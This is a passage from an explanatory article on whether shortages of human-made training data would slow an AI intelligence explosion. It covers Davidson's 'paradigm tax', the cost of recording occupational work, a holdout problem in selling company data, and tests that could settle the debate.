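AI would also lack training data on research methods it had invented. Models have learned the transformer well from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written about it. A replacement invented by AI would have no such literature, so a model that matched human researchers on old methods might do worse than them on the new one. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax. Writing up the discovery once wouldn't be enough to teach the next model, because current models need a concept to appear in many contexts before they learn it well. AI would have to generate that varied material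 itself.

Davidson argues that this tax is also about the same for each new method, and disappears once models learn efficiently. Until then, it could grow if each new method builds on earlier ones that are also missing from human writing.

All of this assumes that progress would accelerate without a data problem, which is disputed. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If successive steps would take 12, 13 and 14 months without a data shortage, a shortage that made each step take 50% longer would stretch them to 18, 19.5 and 21 months, but progress would be slowing even without it.

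In 2025, Davidson had limited confidence that an intelligence explosion would happen. Forethought that year put the chance of one despite limits on compute at 10 to 40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. That estimate came before Davidson's analysis of data, so it includes no reduction for the data problems described here.

### Collecting the missing data afterward

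An intelligence explosion confined to AI research would leave AI without data on most other jobs. Davidson expects this gap to delay the automation of those jobs only briefly, because AI would by then learn as efficiently as people. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

At 2,000 working hours a year, those recordings would take about 670,000 hours per occupation, or 615 million for all 923 occupations in the Labor Department's catalog. That is more than 11 times the expert time developers now buy in a year. At $130 an hour, the recordings would cost $80 billion, about what the five leading American developers will spend on R&D compute in 2026. The actual cost could be much lower, because employers already pay people to do these jobs, so developers would pay only for the right to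 record the work.

Getting companies' permission to use their records may be harder than finding the money to pay for them. A company that sells its records could end up helping its competitors, so it might refuse even when every company would gain if all of them sold. Davidson illustrates this with bread, butter and cheese companies that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profit rises from $3 to $9, and an equal split gives each company $3. If only two sell, the industry's profit rises to $5, but the third company is now the scarce resource and takes $4. Each company would therefore rather hold out while the other two sell.

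He thinks exclusive deals could solve much of this problem, since an AI trained on one company's records could work only for that company. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Exclusive deals would be slower than pooling everyone's data, and they depend on companies trusting the AI developer.

Reed's point that some information appears only when people act also still applies. A fast learner could need less experience with customers, but it would still have to wait for them to buy, complain or cancel. The disagreement about deployment is therefore mostly about speed. Transformer describes one side as expecting the world to start transforming within months of AI improving itself, and the other as expecting the necessary advances to take perhaps five years, 20 years or longer.

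### Which observations would favor each side?

The most direct test would be to stop giving a developer new human-made data and see whether its research systems could keep improving models. The systems would have the same chips and the existing expert data, but AI would have to produce any further data. Davidson's view would gain strong support if models kept improving in medicine and law as quickly as they had with new expert data, while Reed's would gain strong support if they improved only in mathematics and code.

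Sample efficiency is easier to measure. Researchers could give successive models an unfamiliar game or business program and count how many examples each needs to reach a fixed score. The game or program has to be new each time, since a model might otherwise have seen it in training. A steep fall in the number of examples would suggest that models are becoming less dependent on expert data. If the number stayed flat while benchmark scores rose, that would suggest models are improving because their training covers more tasks.

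Fields where models have already passed the best people could show whether the handicap grows. Progress in mathematics appears not to have stopped at the human level, but a growing handicap is least likely there because a program can check proofs. Similar progress on long scientific projects or business decisions, where results take months to arrive, would be much better evidence for Davidson's view.

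A breakdown of developers' purchases by subject would also be informative. Davidson's argument predicts that AI companies will buy fewer research tasks from experts as their systems take over more of the work. If they instead bought more at every stage, and progress slowed whenever deliveries were late, expert time would be limiting the explosion. AI companies hold most of the data for these tests, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues for publishing it.
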